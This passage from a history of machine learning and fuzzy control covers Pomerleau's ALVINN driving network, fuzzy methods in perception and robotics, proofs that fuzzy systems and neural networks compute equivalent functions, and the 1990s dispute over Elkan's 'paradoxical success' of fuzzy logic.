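At first Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial road images from a generator with nearly 200 adjustable parameters. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at about 4 miles per hour. But a network trained only on gentle artificial bends failed on a sharp real one, and a generator for motorways or open country would have been far too complicated.

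Pomerleau therefore had the network watch a person drive, with the camera image as the input and the person's steering as the desired output. This supplied a correct answer for every image at no extra effort. But a competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the footage never shows the road from half a metre too far left or how to steer back. A network trained only on this footage has no example to follow after its first small error. Because its steering affects what the camera sees next, that error leads to an image even less like the ones it was trained on. Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose, but this would be dangerous in traffic, and someone would have to switch off learning during each swerve away from the centre to keep the network from learning to swerve.

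Instead he manufactured the missing views. A program shifted and rotated each image to show the road as it would look from up to 0.6 metres to either side and at up to 6 degrees to the original heading, making 14 extra images from every real one. Each needed its own correct steering direction, which came from a simple geometrical model of steering. If driving straight on for a distance l would leave the van a distance d to one side of a target point in the middle of the road, it should follow an arc of radius

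r = (l² + d²) / (2d)

On the motorway, where l was 45 metres, a van half a metre off centre should follow an arc with a radius of about two kilometres, which requires a very slight turn of the wheel.

Shifting an image also leaves a blank strip at one edge, for the area outside the camera's view. The first method of filling this strip smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear corresponded to the size of the shift, and therefore to the correct steering, so the network learned to steer by the smears. It drove badly because real images contain no smears. A more realistic way of filling the strip cut the steering error on 100 test images by 37 per cent.

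The other danger was that, after a long straight, a network trained only on the latest images would forget how to turn and tend towards always steering straight ahead. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept 200 images and replaced old ones so that left and right turns stayed in balance. He tested this remedy and the shifted images on 100 metres of narrow path, after a training run that ended in a long right-hand bend. A network with neither remedy soon drove off the right side. With shifted images alone, the van stayed on the path but averaged 29 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 63 centimetres. With both, it averaged 3 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres.

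Training took about four minutes of human driving. In another test, at 5 miles per hour, a tube dripped water behind the van so Pomerleau could measure its track. The network's average distance from the centre was 6.9 centimetres, and a human driver's was 5.7. ALVINN also drove a faster vehicle, the Navlab II, in the left lane of a public motorway at up to 55 miles per hour. Its longest run without intervention was 21.2 miles at an average of 45 miles per hour, and 14 cars overtook it during that run.

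Ernst Dickmanns and his group in Germany had already driven at up to 60 miles per hour using hand-written vision software, which tracked features the programmers had chosen, such as painted lines. Their longest run was 12 miles, on a freshly painted autobahn closed to other traffic. ALVINN's clearest advantage was the variety of routes it could learn. Separate networks learned dirt tracks, suburban streets without markings and a route beside railway lines, each in a few minutes and with little or no new programming.

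### Fuzzy methods for images and robots

A fuzzy version of ALVINN would need rules about pixels. Nobody can write them, partly because 960 pixels, each described only as "dark" or "bright", have about 10^289 combinations. A shorter list of rules would not help much either, because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. A bright spot in the upper left may be road, a guardrail or a passing lorry, depending on hundreds of other pixels.

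Fuzzy methods did find uses in perception in these years, in places where somebody could name a small number of quantities. One was sorting pixels into classes. In fuzzy c-means, which Joseph Dunn and James Bezdek developed in the 1970s, each class has a centre, and a pixel belongs to every class to a degree that depends on its distance dᵢ from each centre. In the usual setting:

degree in class i = (1/dᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼ²)

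Suppose the centre for grass has a brightness of 0.2 and the centre for road 0.8. A pixel of brightness 0.6 is then road to degree 25/(25 + 6.25) = 0.8 and grass to degree 0.2. The program moves each centre to the weighted average of all the pixels, using the squared degrees as weights, and repeats both steps until the centres settle. The method suits medical scans, where one pixel often covers two tissues. It learns from the pixels alone, so a person still has to say which class is the road.

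These degrees of membership must add up to one, which causes trouble when a pixel fits none of the classes. A pixel from a red car that is equally unlike grass and asphalt gets a degree of one half in each, the same as a pixel on the boundary between them. In 1993 Raghu Krishnapuram and James Keller proposed a version of the method without this requirement, in which a pixel can have a low degree in every class.

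Image stabilisation was the best-known consumer application. Around 1990 Matsushita, the maker of Panasonic goods, sold camcorders that used fuzzy rules to tell a shaking hand from a moving subject. A conventional program compared successive frames and measured how far each of several regions had moved. If all the regions had moved alike, the hand had probably shaken, and the camera shifted the picture back. If only one had moved, a person or car was probably crossing the scene. The fuzzy rules used only these few motion measurements and did not process the pixels themselves.

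Mobile robots also applied fuzzy rules to what their sensors had found. In the early 1990s Flakey, a robot at SRI International in California, steered indoors with rules about obstacles located by its sonar. It blended the commands for avoiding an obstacle and following a corridor according to how far each situation applied. Around 2000 Homayoun Seraji and Ayanna Howard at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used rules about how "rough" and "steep" the ground was to rate how easily a planetary rover could cross it. An engineer can check such a rule against common sense, but the rating also depends on how accurately the vision program counts the rocks and estimates the slope.

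ALVINN eventually used rules too, written in terms of named things such as roads and obstacles. Pomerleau and his colleagues Jay Gowdy and Charles Thorpe linked several networks to a map and used ordinary (not fuzzy) rules to choose between them. The rules selected the two-lane network on a two-lane road and gave the obstacle network control when its output was a sharp turn. The van drove half a mile through a suburb, crossed three junctions, avoided parked cars and stopped within a metre of its destination.

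### Steering by the grass

Pomerleau objected to calling networks black boxes, which was reasonable for a network with only four hidden units. He drew each unit's weights as a picture and could often recognise what the unit detected. On single-lane roads of constant width, the units responded to road-shaped patches. When the width varied, they responded to the road's edges, and on motorways to the painted lines. Some units' weights made no obvious sense, so he also moved an artificial road step by step across the image and plotted what each unit contributed to the correct steering direction. One network had been trained on a road without left-hand bends. Its weights looked unremarkable, but the plots showed that it suppressed the correct output whenever the road required a left turn. The method works because road images vary in only two ways that matter, position and heading, and few other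 tasks are so simple.

The weight pictures also showed why one motorway network failed dangerously. It had trained on two miles of road with grass along the left side, which appeared as a dark triangle in the upper corner of the image. The triangle's size was a good guide to the van's position, so backpropagation had given it large weights. On test images where a guardrail hid the grass, the steering error more than doubled, and Pomerleau concluded that the van would have left the road. The network's best run was four miles. It ended when the network swerved at a bridge that had concrete barriers instead of grass.

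A longer training drive would not necessarily fix this. Bridges are rare, and a network that steers by the grass gains a little accuracy on thousands of ordinary images and loses a lot on a few, so its total error may still be lower. Adding random speckle to the images, a common remedy at the time, made the problem worse because it hid the thin painted lines and left the large patch of grass visible. The network improved when a program imitated the disturbance in three out of four presentations by recolouring a patch of the image or adding a new one, usually near the upper corners. It then learned to rely mainly on the left lane marking, handled the guardrail and passed the bridge on its 21.2-mile run. Both distances come from best runs, not averages, so their ratio means little, but the weights and the guardrail tests support the same explanation.

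In *Robot Navigation*, Millán criticises hand-made controllers because their designer must anticipate every situation the robot might face, and he offers learning as the alternative. With ALVINN, the designer still had to anticipate some situations. The network coped with guardrails because Pomerleau had seen one network fail and had written a program that produced similar disturbances. The program did not simulate changes in road width, and one such change ended the record run.

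### Estimating when the network is wrong

People are poor judges of which inputs will be unfamiliar to a network. A driver hardly notices when a guardrail replaces grass, but for the motorway network this was a drastic change. Yet networks trained on the campus path in just one of sun, cloud or rain could also drive in the other two. They failed in snow, because it made the road darker than its surroundings instead of brighter. Since nobody could list the unfamiliar cases in advance, Pomerleau looked for a warning that the network could produce while driving.

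His first method measured how far the output differed from a proper hill. At a fork the network often produced two hills, one for each branch, and on an unfamiliar type of road the peak was usually too low. On average, this deviation had a correlation of 0.82 with the steering error, measured against a human driver's steering. But the method missed some cases. When a long stretch of the right-hand lane marking was missing, as it might be at an exit, a network trained on unbroken lines gave an output that looked slightly better than normal.

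Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes the second method, which added 960 output units and trained them to redraw the input image from the few hidden units. So few units cannot store an arbitrary picture, only the features that kept recurring in training. The network therefore redraws a familiar road well and an unfamiliar one badly, and one minus the correlation between the input and the redrawn image serves as the warning. Over a quarter of a mile, this warning had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error. However, that stretch began as a single-lane path and ended as a two-lane street, so much of the agreement may come from this one large change, which is easier to detect than a slightly misleading image on the same road.

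The system used the warning to slow the van and to choose between networks. Running several networks side by side, it drove on roads of one, two and four lanes at up to 30 miles per hour. Researchers still use reconstruction to flag unfamiliar images. Pomerleau noted, however, that the method depended on a small hidden layer and a narrow range of training images, and he had tested it only on driving. It also measures whether an image looks familiar, not whether the steering is right, so a seam of tar that looks just like paint would raise no warning.

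## 1991 to 1997: fuzzy systems and neural networks shown to compute the same functions

ALVINN learned its weights from a few minutes of a person's driving, while the steam engine controller used rules based on what people knew about boilers. Both programs compute a function, which is a fixed procedure for turning input numbers into an output number. Between 1989 and 1997, a series of proofs showed that neural networks and fuzzy systems can compute the same functions, in some cases exactly.

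### Close to any curve, given enough parts

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, asked whether the early successes of neural networks were "merely flukes". They proved that a network with one hidden layer can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function, everywhere within a bounded range of inputs, if it has enough hidden units. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, reached much the same result independently. For any continuous function f of inputs between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε above zero, there is a sum

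G(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ · σ(wⱼ·x + θⱼ), with |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the range.

Here σ is the sigmoid, wⱼ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs to hidden unit j, θⱼ shifts the point at which the unit switches on, and αⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that any continuous, bounded curve that isn't flat can replace the sigmoid.

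With one input, this works because a sigmoid unit with a very large weight is almost a step, and enough small steps make a staircase that follows any curve.

Fuzzy rules can approximate the same curve with straight line segments. Suppose the designer places triangular fuzzy sets so that each peaks where its neighbours reach zero, and makes the value of f at each peak the conclusion of that set's rule. The weighted average then joins these values with straight lines. If f changes by at most L per unit of input and the peaks are h apart, the error is at most Lh/2. For example, suppose a heat command changes by at most 2 units per unit of pressure error. Over a pressure-error range of 10 units, 101 rules spaced 0.1 apart keep the error in the command within 0.1.

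According to *Fuzzy Systems Are Universal Approximators for a Smooth Function And Its Derivatives*, by Kreinovich, Nguyen and Yam, several people, including Li-Xin Wang, proved the universal approximation theorem for fuzzy systems with any number of inputs almost simultaneously between 1990 and 1992. Kosko (1994), in *Fuzzy systems as universal approximators*, pictured each rule as a patch covering part of the function's graph, with the system averaging where patches overlap. Castro (1995), in *Fuzzy logic controllers are universal approximators*, extended the result to many kinds of fuzzy logic and membership function, and offered it as an explanation of why fuzzy control performed so well in practice. The explanation is weak, because ordinary polynomials have the same property and are not expected to make good controllers.

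### What the theorems leave out

The theorems do not specify how many units or rules a task needs. Cybenko suspected that most problems would take "astronomical numbers of terms". A grid of fuzzy rules at the spacing above needs 10,201 rules for two inputs and about 10^18 for nine, the number of inputs at the Norwich sewage works. Kosko (1998), in *Global Stability of Generalized Additive Fuzzy Systems*, calls this growth "rule explosion" and recommends using a limited number of rules to cover the peaks and dips of the function.

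Networks can do better on some functions. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that for functions meeting a certain smoothness condition, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n with n hidden units, however many inputs there are. If instead the building blocks are fixed in advance, as they are when a designer draws the fuzzy sets and adjusts only the conclusions, the worst-case error for the same functions cannot fall faster than 1/n^(2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With nine inputs, cutting the squared error to a tenth would take about ten times as many hidden units but more than 30,000 times as many rules. (The 1/n hides a constant that depends on the function and can itself be enormous.)

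The theorems also do not provide a way to find the right weights. Cybenko's proof assumes that networks cannot approximate some function and derives a contradiction, so it does not show how to construct a network. Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. The motorway network that steered by the grass failed because of inadequate learning, since better weights existed.

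The guarantee is weaker for decisions with a sharp boundary, such as "road" or "not road". The part of the input range that a network misclassifies can be made arbitrarily small, but Cybenko pointed out that the theorem does not determine where that part lies. If bridges take up a thousandth of the range, a network can misclassify every bridge and still classify 99.9 per cent of the range correctly.

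An approximation can also be close to a function in value but not in slope. A staircase, for example, can stay within 0.1 of a smooth command and still jump at every step. Slope matters in a closed loop because it determines how strongly the controller reacts to a small change. Hornik proved that neural networks with enough units can also match the slopes of a smooth function, and Kreinovich and colleagues proved the same for fuzzy systems with enough rules. None of these theorems applies outside the chosen range.

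### From Gaussian rules to radial units

Two systems that approximate the same function may still differ from each other. Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, showed that certain fuzzy systems and certain radial-basis networks compute exactly the same function. A radial-basis network is a neural network in which each hidden unit responds to the input's distance from a centre, a point in the input space, and responds most strongly when the input lies on that point.

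Take a Takagi-Sugeno controller in which rule k has the form "if x₁ is about m₁ and x₂ is about m₂, the output is cₖ". Let each "about" be a Gaussian, or bell curve, of width σ. Multiplying the two degrees gives the firing strength:

wₖ = e^(−(x₁ − m₁)²/σ²) · e^(−(x₂ − m₂)²/σ²) = e^(−((x₁ − m₁)² + (x₂ − m₂)²)/σ²)

The exponents add, and their sum contains the squared distance between the input and the point (m₁, m₂). The firing strength is therefore exactly the response of a radial unit centred there. The controller's output, Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ, is that of a radial-basis network with cₖ as its output weights. Jang and Sun gave five conditions:

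1. The network has one radial unit for each rule.
2. Every rule concludes in a constant.
3. The membership functions within a rule are Gaussians of the same width.
4. The firing strength is the product of the degrees.
5. Both systems combine their parts in the same way, by a weighted average or a weighted sum.

The steam engine's controller fails the fourth condition because it took the smaller degree of membership instead of the product. *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the Gaussian shape may be unnecessary. That seems too broad for two or more inputs, since Gaussians are the only bump-shaped curves whose product depends only on distance from the centre.

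The fifth condition makes a large difference outside the range the designer considered. Suppose a boiler controller has two rules. If the pressure error is "zero" (centred on 0), it leaves the heat alone, and if the error is "high" (centred on 10), it changes the heat by −5. Both sets have a width of 7. At an error of 40, far outside the range, the "high" rule fires with a strength of about one hundred-millionth, and the "zero" rule fires more weakly still. A weighted average therefore gives almost exactly −5, as if the "high" rule fitted perfectly, while a weighted sum gives almost no change in heat. A reader could not tell from the two rules which result to expect.

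Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, objected that the list of conditions for equivalence omitted the requirement that no two rules share a membership function. Most fuzzy systems violate this requirement because a term such as "hot" appears in one rule with "dry" and in another with "wet". When such a system is converted to a network and trained, the two units for "hot" can change separately, so converting back can give two definitions of "hot" for the same input. Andersen and colleagues proposed keeping the centres on a grid during training. Jang replied that the original claim concerned only the calculation from input to output. He was right about that narrower claim, but anyone who wants to convert the trained network back into rules needs the extra restriction.

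Wu and colleagues describe later work by Hunt and others that extended the equivalence to rules whose conclusions are formulas. They also describe a match between fuzzy systems and the mixture of experts, a 1991 design in which a "gating" network sets the weight given to each of several smaller models. The rules' firing strengths serve as the gating weights, and their conclusions serve as the experts. Many current large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, although these usually use only a few experts at a time and each expert is itself a large network. Despite the similarity, nobody can read such a model as a rule base. Kosko (2022), in *Uniform Convergence of Probability Mixtures that Represent Combined Fuzzy Systems*, rewrites fuzzy rules as mixtures of probability distributions, which allows several experts' rule bases to be combined by mixing them.

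### An ordinary network written as rules

ALVINN used sigmoid units rather than radial ones. In *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?* (1997), Benítez, Castro and Requena translated sigmoid networks, the more common kind, into fuzzy rules as well, and concluded that they need no longer be considered black boxes.

The translation depends on a property of the sigmoid f(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), also called the logistic function. If f(s) is read as a degree of truth, its odds are f(s)/(1 − f(s)) = e^s. Since e^(x+y) = e^x · e^y, the odds of f(x + y) are the odds of f(x) multiplied by the odds of f(y). In terms of the degrees a = f(x) and b = f(y), this gives

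f(x + y) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

Benítez and colleagues treated this formula as a connective, the "interactive or". Each hidden unit can then be read as a rule with one condition for each input. The unit's output is the degree to which the combined conditions hold, and its output weight is the rule's conclusion. The connective behaves more like weighing evidence than like an ordinary "or", with 0.5 as neutral. Two degrees of 0.8 combine to 0.94, while 0.8 and 0.2 combine to 0.5. An ordinary "or" would give at least 0.8 in both cases.

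The stripe detector, with its weights of −1, 2 and −1 and its sigmoid settings of 4 and 0.8, can be read as such a rule, roughly "if the left pixel is dark, or the middle one is bright, or the right one is dark, there is a line", plus a constant term that counts against a line. For a painted line the odds are 0.67 × 1,339 × 0.67 × 0.041, or about 24.5, which again gives an output of 0.96. But the condition "the left pixel is dark" has the degree f(−4 × brightness), which is at most 0.5, so even a perfectly black pixel is only half dark. A reader who takes the words in their usual sense will therefore misunderstand the rule.

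The same detector also fits Jang and Sun's form. Consider two rules with Gaussian sets, a squared width σ² of 0.1 and a weighted average:

- If the three brightness values are about 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2, the output is 1.
- If they are about 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the output is 0.

These rules give exactly the detector's output for every input, and they are much easier to understand. Another pair of rules, with a squared width of 0.05, also gives exactly the same output. One of them has an output of 1 for values of about 0.45, 1.0 and 0.45, and the other has an output of 0 for values of about 0.55, 0.8 and 0.55. One function can therefore have several sets of rules, and the function does not show which set describes what the detector actually detects.

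Benítez and colleagues' interactive-or translation gives four rules for ALVINN with 960 conditions each, one for every pixel. Pomerleau's pictures of the weights were far more useful. The translation is exact, but this makes it a weak explanation because it contains the same numbers as the network and is just as long.

### Training rules from examples

If a fuzzy system is a kind of network, engineers can train it like one. Jang's ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system) became the most popular way to do so. Wu and colleagues describe ANFIS as a Takagi-Sugeno controller laid out in five layers, which compute in turn the degrees of membership, the rules' firing strengths, each rule's share of the total strength, each rule's conclusion multiplied by its share, and the sum of these products.

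Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the fuzzy sets still and finds the best conclusions. Take the boiler controller with "zero" at 0 and "high" at 10, and suppose its conclusions c₁ and c₂ are unknown. A pressure error of 1.6 gives the rules shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and an error of 6 gives 0.4 and 0.6. If an operator changed the heat by −1 in the first case and −3 in the second, then

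0.8c₁ + 0.2c₂ = −1

0.4c₁ + 0.6c₂ = −3

and so c₁ = 0 and c₂ = −5. With thousands of readings no pair of conclusions fits them all, and the program uses least squares, a standard method that finds the smallest total squared error in one calculation.

The second step holds the conclusions still and moves the fuzzy sets by backpropagation. For rule k, the output y changes with the centre mₖ at the rate

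(share of rule k) · (cₖ − y) · 2(x − mₖ)/σ².

Suppose another reading of 6 came with a heat change of −3.5, which makes the controller's −3 too weak by 0.5. With a step size of 1, the centre of "high" moves from 10 to 9.9, so an error of 6 counts as slightly higher and the controller cuts the heat more. The centre of "zero" also moves, to −0.15, an early sign that training can make the words stop matching their meanings.

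Researchers could now apply methods developed for neural networks to fuzzy systems. One such method is dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Wu and colleagues adapted it to switch off random rules instead. Fuzzy systems can also have the same faults as networks. Wu and colleagues warn that ANFIS easily overfits, meaning it matches its training examples closely but does worse on new ones.

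### Why safety does not follow from the kind of function

When a fuzzy controller and a network compute the same function, they send the same command for every input. In the same car with the same delay, they hold the lane equally well or leave the road at the same point. An argument that fuzzy control is safer therefore has to rest on how engineers build, check or repair the controller, rather than on the kind of function it computes.

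How easily a person can check a system by eye depends most on its size. The stripe detector, a network with three weights, is far easier to check than a fuzzy system with 10,201 rules.

A controller is easier to correct when each number affects only a small range of inputs. In the 101-rule heat controller with triangular sets, changing the conclusion of the rule at 3 alters the command only for inputs between 2.9 and 3.1, so an engineer can leave the rest of the table alone. In the staircase network, changing the output weight of the step at 3 shifts the command for every input above 3, so the engineer has to check most of the range. The fuzzy controller has this advantage because it uses narrow bumps instead of steps, and networks with narrow radial-basis units share it. However, covering a space with many inputs takes a great many narrow bumps.

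The numbers in a fuzzy rule can come from an operator or from data. An engineer can ask the operator who supplied a rule why it calls for less heat, but has no one to ask about a conclusion that ANFIS fitted to 1,000 readings. Fuzzy rules trained on Pomerleau's unaltered driving footage would have lacked examples of recovering from an error, just as a network did.

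## 1993 to 1999: the dispute over why fuzzy controllers worked

By 1993 fuzzy controllers were driving trains and steadying camcorders, while many logicians still considered fuzzy logic unsound. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called this a paradox. In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, Elkan (1993) argued that the controllers worked because they were simple, and that fuzzy logic would run into trouble on harder tasks. Elkan, Berenji and colleagues (1994) published a revised version under the same title in the magazine *IEEE Expert*, with fifteen replies and a final answer from Elkan. Some of the replies were angry, and Zadeh and Mamdani were among those who wrote one.

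### A proof that fuzzy logic has only two values

Elkan began with four postulates, in which t(A) is the degree of truth of a statement A:

t(A and B) = min( t(A), t(B) )

t(A or B) = max( t(A), t(B) )

t(not A) = 1 − t(A)

t(A) = t(B) if A and B are logically equivalent

The first three come from Zadeh's 1965 paper. The fourth looks harmless, since two statements that always agree should presumably be equally true. But consider "not (A and not B)" and "B or (not A and not B)". In ordinary logic both are ways of writing "if A, then B", because each is false only when A is true and B is false. Teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh suggest trying A = 1/4 and B = 1/3:

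not (A and not B) = 1 − min(1/4, 2/3) = 0.75

B or (not A and not B) = max( 1/3, min(3/4, 2/3) ) = 0.67

The fourth postulate requires these two numbers to be equal, so it rules out this pair of degrees. Elkan showed that the two formulas disagree whenever t(A) < t(B) < 1 − t(A), which covers a quarter of all possible pairs. Repeating the argument with A and B swapped, with "not A" in place of A, or with both changes rules out the other three quarters. The only pairs left are those where the two degrees are equal or add up to one. If any statement is completely true, every other statement must then be completely true or completely false, which reduces fuzzy logic to ordinary two-valued logic.

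George Klir and Bo Yuan objected that the 1994 version assumed only one equivalence, which excludes only the first quarter. They were right about the wording, but the gap is easy to close because a law of logic is supposed to hold for any statements substituted into it.

Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets made the stronger objection that no serious author on fuzzy sets had ever adopted the fourth postulate in so strong a form. Zadeh traced the trouble to the "and (B or not B)" that the second formula adds to the first. In ordinary logic "B or not B" is always true, so adding it changes nothing, but in fuzzy logic its degree here is 2/3, which lowers the result from 0.75 to 0.67. Fuzzy logic drops this law by design, so that a man 1.75 metres tall can be "tall" to degree 0.5 and "not tall" to degree 0.5. Enrique Ruspini and Ronald Yager both pointed out that the collapse follows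 from the law in one line, because max(b, 1 − b) equals 1 only if b is 0 or 1. *On Elkan's theorems* (Bělohlávek and Klir, 2007) later clarified the claim with simple proofs.

The objection is correct. Elkan proved something true about a system that nobody was using. Still, the theorem is a useful warning to people who read fuzzy rules, because readers simplify as they go. Suppose a boiler controller cuts the heat by 5 units if the pressure is "high and rising", and also by 5 units if it is "high and not rising". A tidy engineer would merge the two into one rule for "high". Suppose the pressure is high to degree 0.8 and rising to degree 0.5, and a third rule, which leaves the heat alone, fires with strength 0.2. The separate rules fire with strength 0.5 each, and the weighted average is −5 × 1.0/1.2 = −4.17. The merged rule fires with strength 0.8, and the average is −5 × 0.8/1.0 = −4.00.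 The difference is small, and tuning would absorb it, but the engineer has changed the controller's behaviour with an edit that looks like mere tidying. (This particular merger would be harmless in a controller that multiplies degrees instead of taking the smaller one.)

### The watermelon and the plane crash

Elkan's next argument concerned expert systems, which apply a large body of stated knowledge to tasks such as diagnosis or scheduling. These systems often have to combine uncertain evidence. Suppose a melon is a watermelon if it is red inside and green outside. For a particular melon, the evidence that it is red inside has a strength of 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has a strength of 0.8. Fuzzy logic takes the smaller number, so the combined evidence that the melon is a watermelon has a strength of 0.5. Elkan thought it should be higher, because among melons each of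 these signs makes the other more believable.

Dubois and colleagues answered that probability theory would not give a higher number either, since two things can't be more likely together than the less likely one is alone. Both sides have a point, because "strength of evidence" is ambiguous. If 0.5 is the final probability that the melon is red inside, with its green skin already taken into account, the answer can't exceed 0.5. But if the 0.5 comes from a blurred photograph of the cut melon and the 0.8 from a separate look at the skin, the two observations should strengthen each other.

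Yager offered a family of connectives that do this. They have a neutral value, and two numbers above it combine to at least the larger of them. The "interactive or" that Benítez and colleagues used in 1997 to translate networks into rules belongs to this family. With 0.5 as its neutral value, it combines 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.86. Using such a connective handles the example but means accepting much of Elkan's general point that no fixed operator suits every case. Someone has to know enough about melons to say that redness and greenness support each other. B. Chandrasekaran's group had found the same in medicine when it built a diagnostic program in the 1980s. The way doctors combined two findings depended on the findings and on the disease, so the group wrote separate combination rules for different cases.

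Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel gave a starker example. John Doe's plane has crashed, and nobody knows whether he survived. If "John Doe is alive" has a degree of truth of 0.5, then "John Doe is dead" and "John Doe is both dead and alive" do too. They concluded that a machine meant to reason like a person must use probability.

The example misuses the degrees, because John Doe is either alive or dead and it is only unknown which. Dubois and colleagues recommended handling missing information with possibility theory, a relative of fuzzy set theory that gives each statement one number for how possible it is and another for how certain it is. After the crash, "alive" and "dead" are both possible to degree 1 and certain to degree 0, and "both dead and alive" is possible to degree 0. Elkan doubted that the line between vague words and missing information was always clear, and suggested,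 much as Cheeseman had, that the degree to which 1.80 metres is "tall" might be a probability.

Elkan had also searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and, judging by the abstracts, found no report of a deployed expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. At a 1993 conference on applications, three of the 16 deployed systems used fuzzy sets to classify their inputs, but none used fuzzy operators for the reasoning that followed.

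Zadeh named CADIAG-2 as a counter-example, as did Dubois and colleagues. Klaus-Peter Adlassnig and his colleagues had been developing this large medical diagnosis program in Vienna since around 1980. The Edinburgh notes also list it as a system that Elkan missed. Elkan called the work impressive but replied that medical expert systems are especially hard to bring into real use. CADIAG-2 shows that a substantial fuzzy expert system was possible. The exchange did not settle how far doctors relied on it in routine work, so it remained unclear whether CADIAG-2 also refuted the narrower claim about deployment. One or two exceptions would not have changed the overall picture much, because fuzzy expert systems were still rare while fuzzy controllers were common, and that imbalance needed an explanation.

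### Five features of working controllers

Elkan looked for the explanation in the design of the controllers. Almost all the deployed ones, he found, had five things in common:

1. They had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20.
2. No rule used another rule's conclusion as its own condition, so there were no chains of reasoning.
3. The rules linked sensor readings directly to settings such as a valve position, without a causal model of the plant.
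4. Engineers or learning programs had tuned the numbers in the rules and membership functions.
5. The controllers used fuzzy operators, usually minimum and maximum.

Elkan attributed the controllers' success to their small rule bases, the absence of chained rules, the direct links from inputs to outputs, and the tuning. He thought the fuzzy operators were inessential. His reasoning rested on the credit assignment problem, which is the problem of deciding what to change inside a system when one can observe only its overall performance. If a controller has twenty unchained rules and the boiler overheats when the pressure is slightly high, an engineer can find the few rules that were firing. Changing one of them affects little else, a small change in a number makes a small change in behaviour, and the engineer can repeat the experiment as often as necessary.

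The sinter plant on Teesside had already shown how much tuning could matter even when the rules stayed the same. Elkan also quoted Mamdani and Sembi as saying that Waterman's work on rule-based decision making had inspired fuzzy process control as much as Zadeh's theory had.

Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center replied that Elkan had reversed cause and effect. Fuzzy controllers need few rules because each fuzzy set covers a wide range of readings and the controller interpolates between the rules. The arithmetic supports him, since two overlapping rules can take a heat command smoothly from 0 to −5, whereas a table with sharp boundaries needs 51 entries to do so in steps of 0.1. Berenji also disputed that all the controllers were shallow. Michio Sugeno's group in Tokyo had built a fuzzy controller for a helicopter in which one level of rules fed the next, and the robot at SRI International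 used several levels to decide how much each rule should count.

Mamdani's explanation was closer to Elkan's. Changing one gain of a PID controller changes its response everywhere, but an engineer can adjust a fuzzy rule for one situation without changing the response in distant situations. He objected mainly to the word "paradox". He argued that a good fuzzy controller neither confirms nor depends on the theory that inspired it, just as nobody takes working logic circuits as proof that George Boole was right about the laws of human thought.

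Other defenders conceded more to Elkan than their tone suggested. Klir and Yuan wrote that most simple fuzzy controllers on the market did not explicitly use fuzzy logic, only fuzzy sets to approximate a control function. Zadeh distinguished a narrow sense of "fuzzy logic", a system of reasoning with many truth values, from a wide sense that includes everything people do with fuzzy sets. He said the narrow kind played a very minor role in control. Jeff Pelletier, a philosopher who owned a fuzzy camera and liked it, thought the camera had about as much to do with fuzzy logic as a light switch has to do with formal logic.

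### Overlapping sets mattered more than the operators

A direct test of Elkan's claim would change only the fuzzy operators. Chandrasekaran recalled a similar experiment on Mycin, a medical expert system of the 1970s that attached a numerical certainty to each rule. Cooper and Clancey made these numbers much coarser, and Mycin solved its cases as well as before, because its medical knowledge was good enough to accept or reject most conclusions by a wide margin.

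The same test is easy to do on paper with the steam-engine rules. With a pressure error of 6 and a change of 2, four rules apply, and taking the smaller degree as the firing strength gives a heat change of −3.71. Multiplying the degrees instead gives firing strengths of 0.32, 0.08, 0.48 and 0.12, and a heat change of

0.32 × 0 + 0.08 × (−3) + 0.48 × (−5) + 0.12 × (−8) = −3.60.

The operator hardly matters here. Ordinary interpolation in a table with two rows and two columns gives exactly the second result, without any fuzzy logic. Removing the overlap between the sets, however, changes the behaviour a lot. With sharp boundaries, the error counts as "high" and the change as "steady", so the command is −5, and it jumps to 0 as soon as the error falls below the boundary.

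The comparison on the MIT research reactor supports the same conclusion, since fuzzy logic made the same rule structure less sensitive to noise. So Elkan was right about the minimum and maximum, but the fuzzy sets were useful. He partly acknowledged this by counting smooth numerical factors among the real advantages, but he claimed that other numerical rules could provide the same smoothness. He cited Claude Sammut and Donald Michie, who had controlled a simulated spacecraft with rules of another kind.

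Nader Vadiee and Mohammad Jamshidi granted that other formalisms would mostly work too, but said they would need more memory and development time. This is probably the best case for fuzzy control in these years. Fuzzy control gave engineers a quick way to turn a few rough statements into a smooth nonlinear controller that they could adjust. In a 1991 lecture, Takeo Kanade described Matsushita's image stabiliser at length without mentioning that it used fuzzy logic. Elkan took this as a sign of resistance to the technology, but it also suggests that a person could explain the stabiliser without using fuzzy theory.

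In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejects the division between controllers, where fuzzy logic supposedly works, and expert systems, where it supposedly doesn't. Serchuk adds that refuting Elkan does not by itself justify fuzzy logic, and that its supporters still have to give a positive reason for using it to model vagueness and uncertainty.

### Athans against Zadeh

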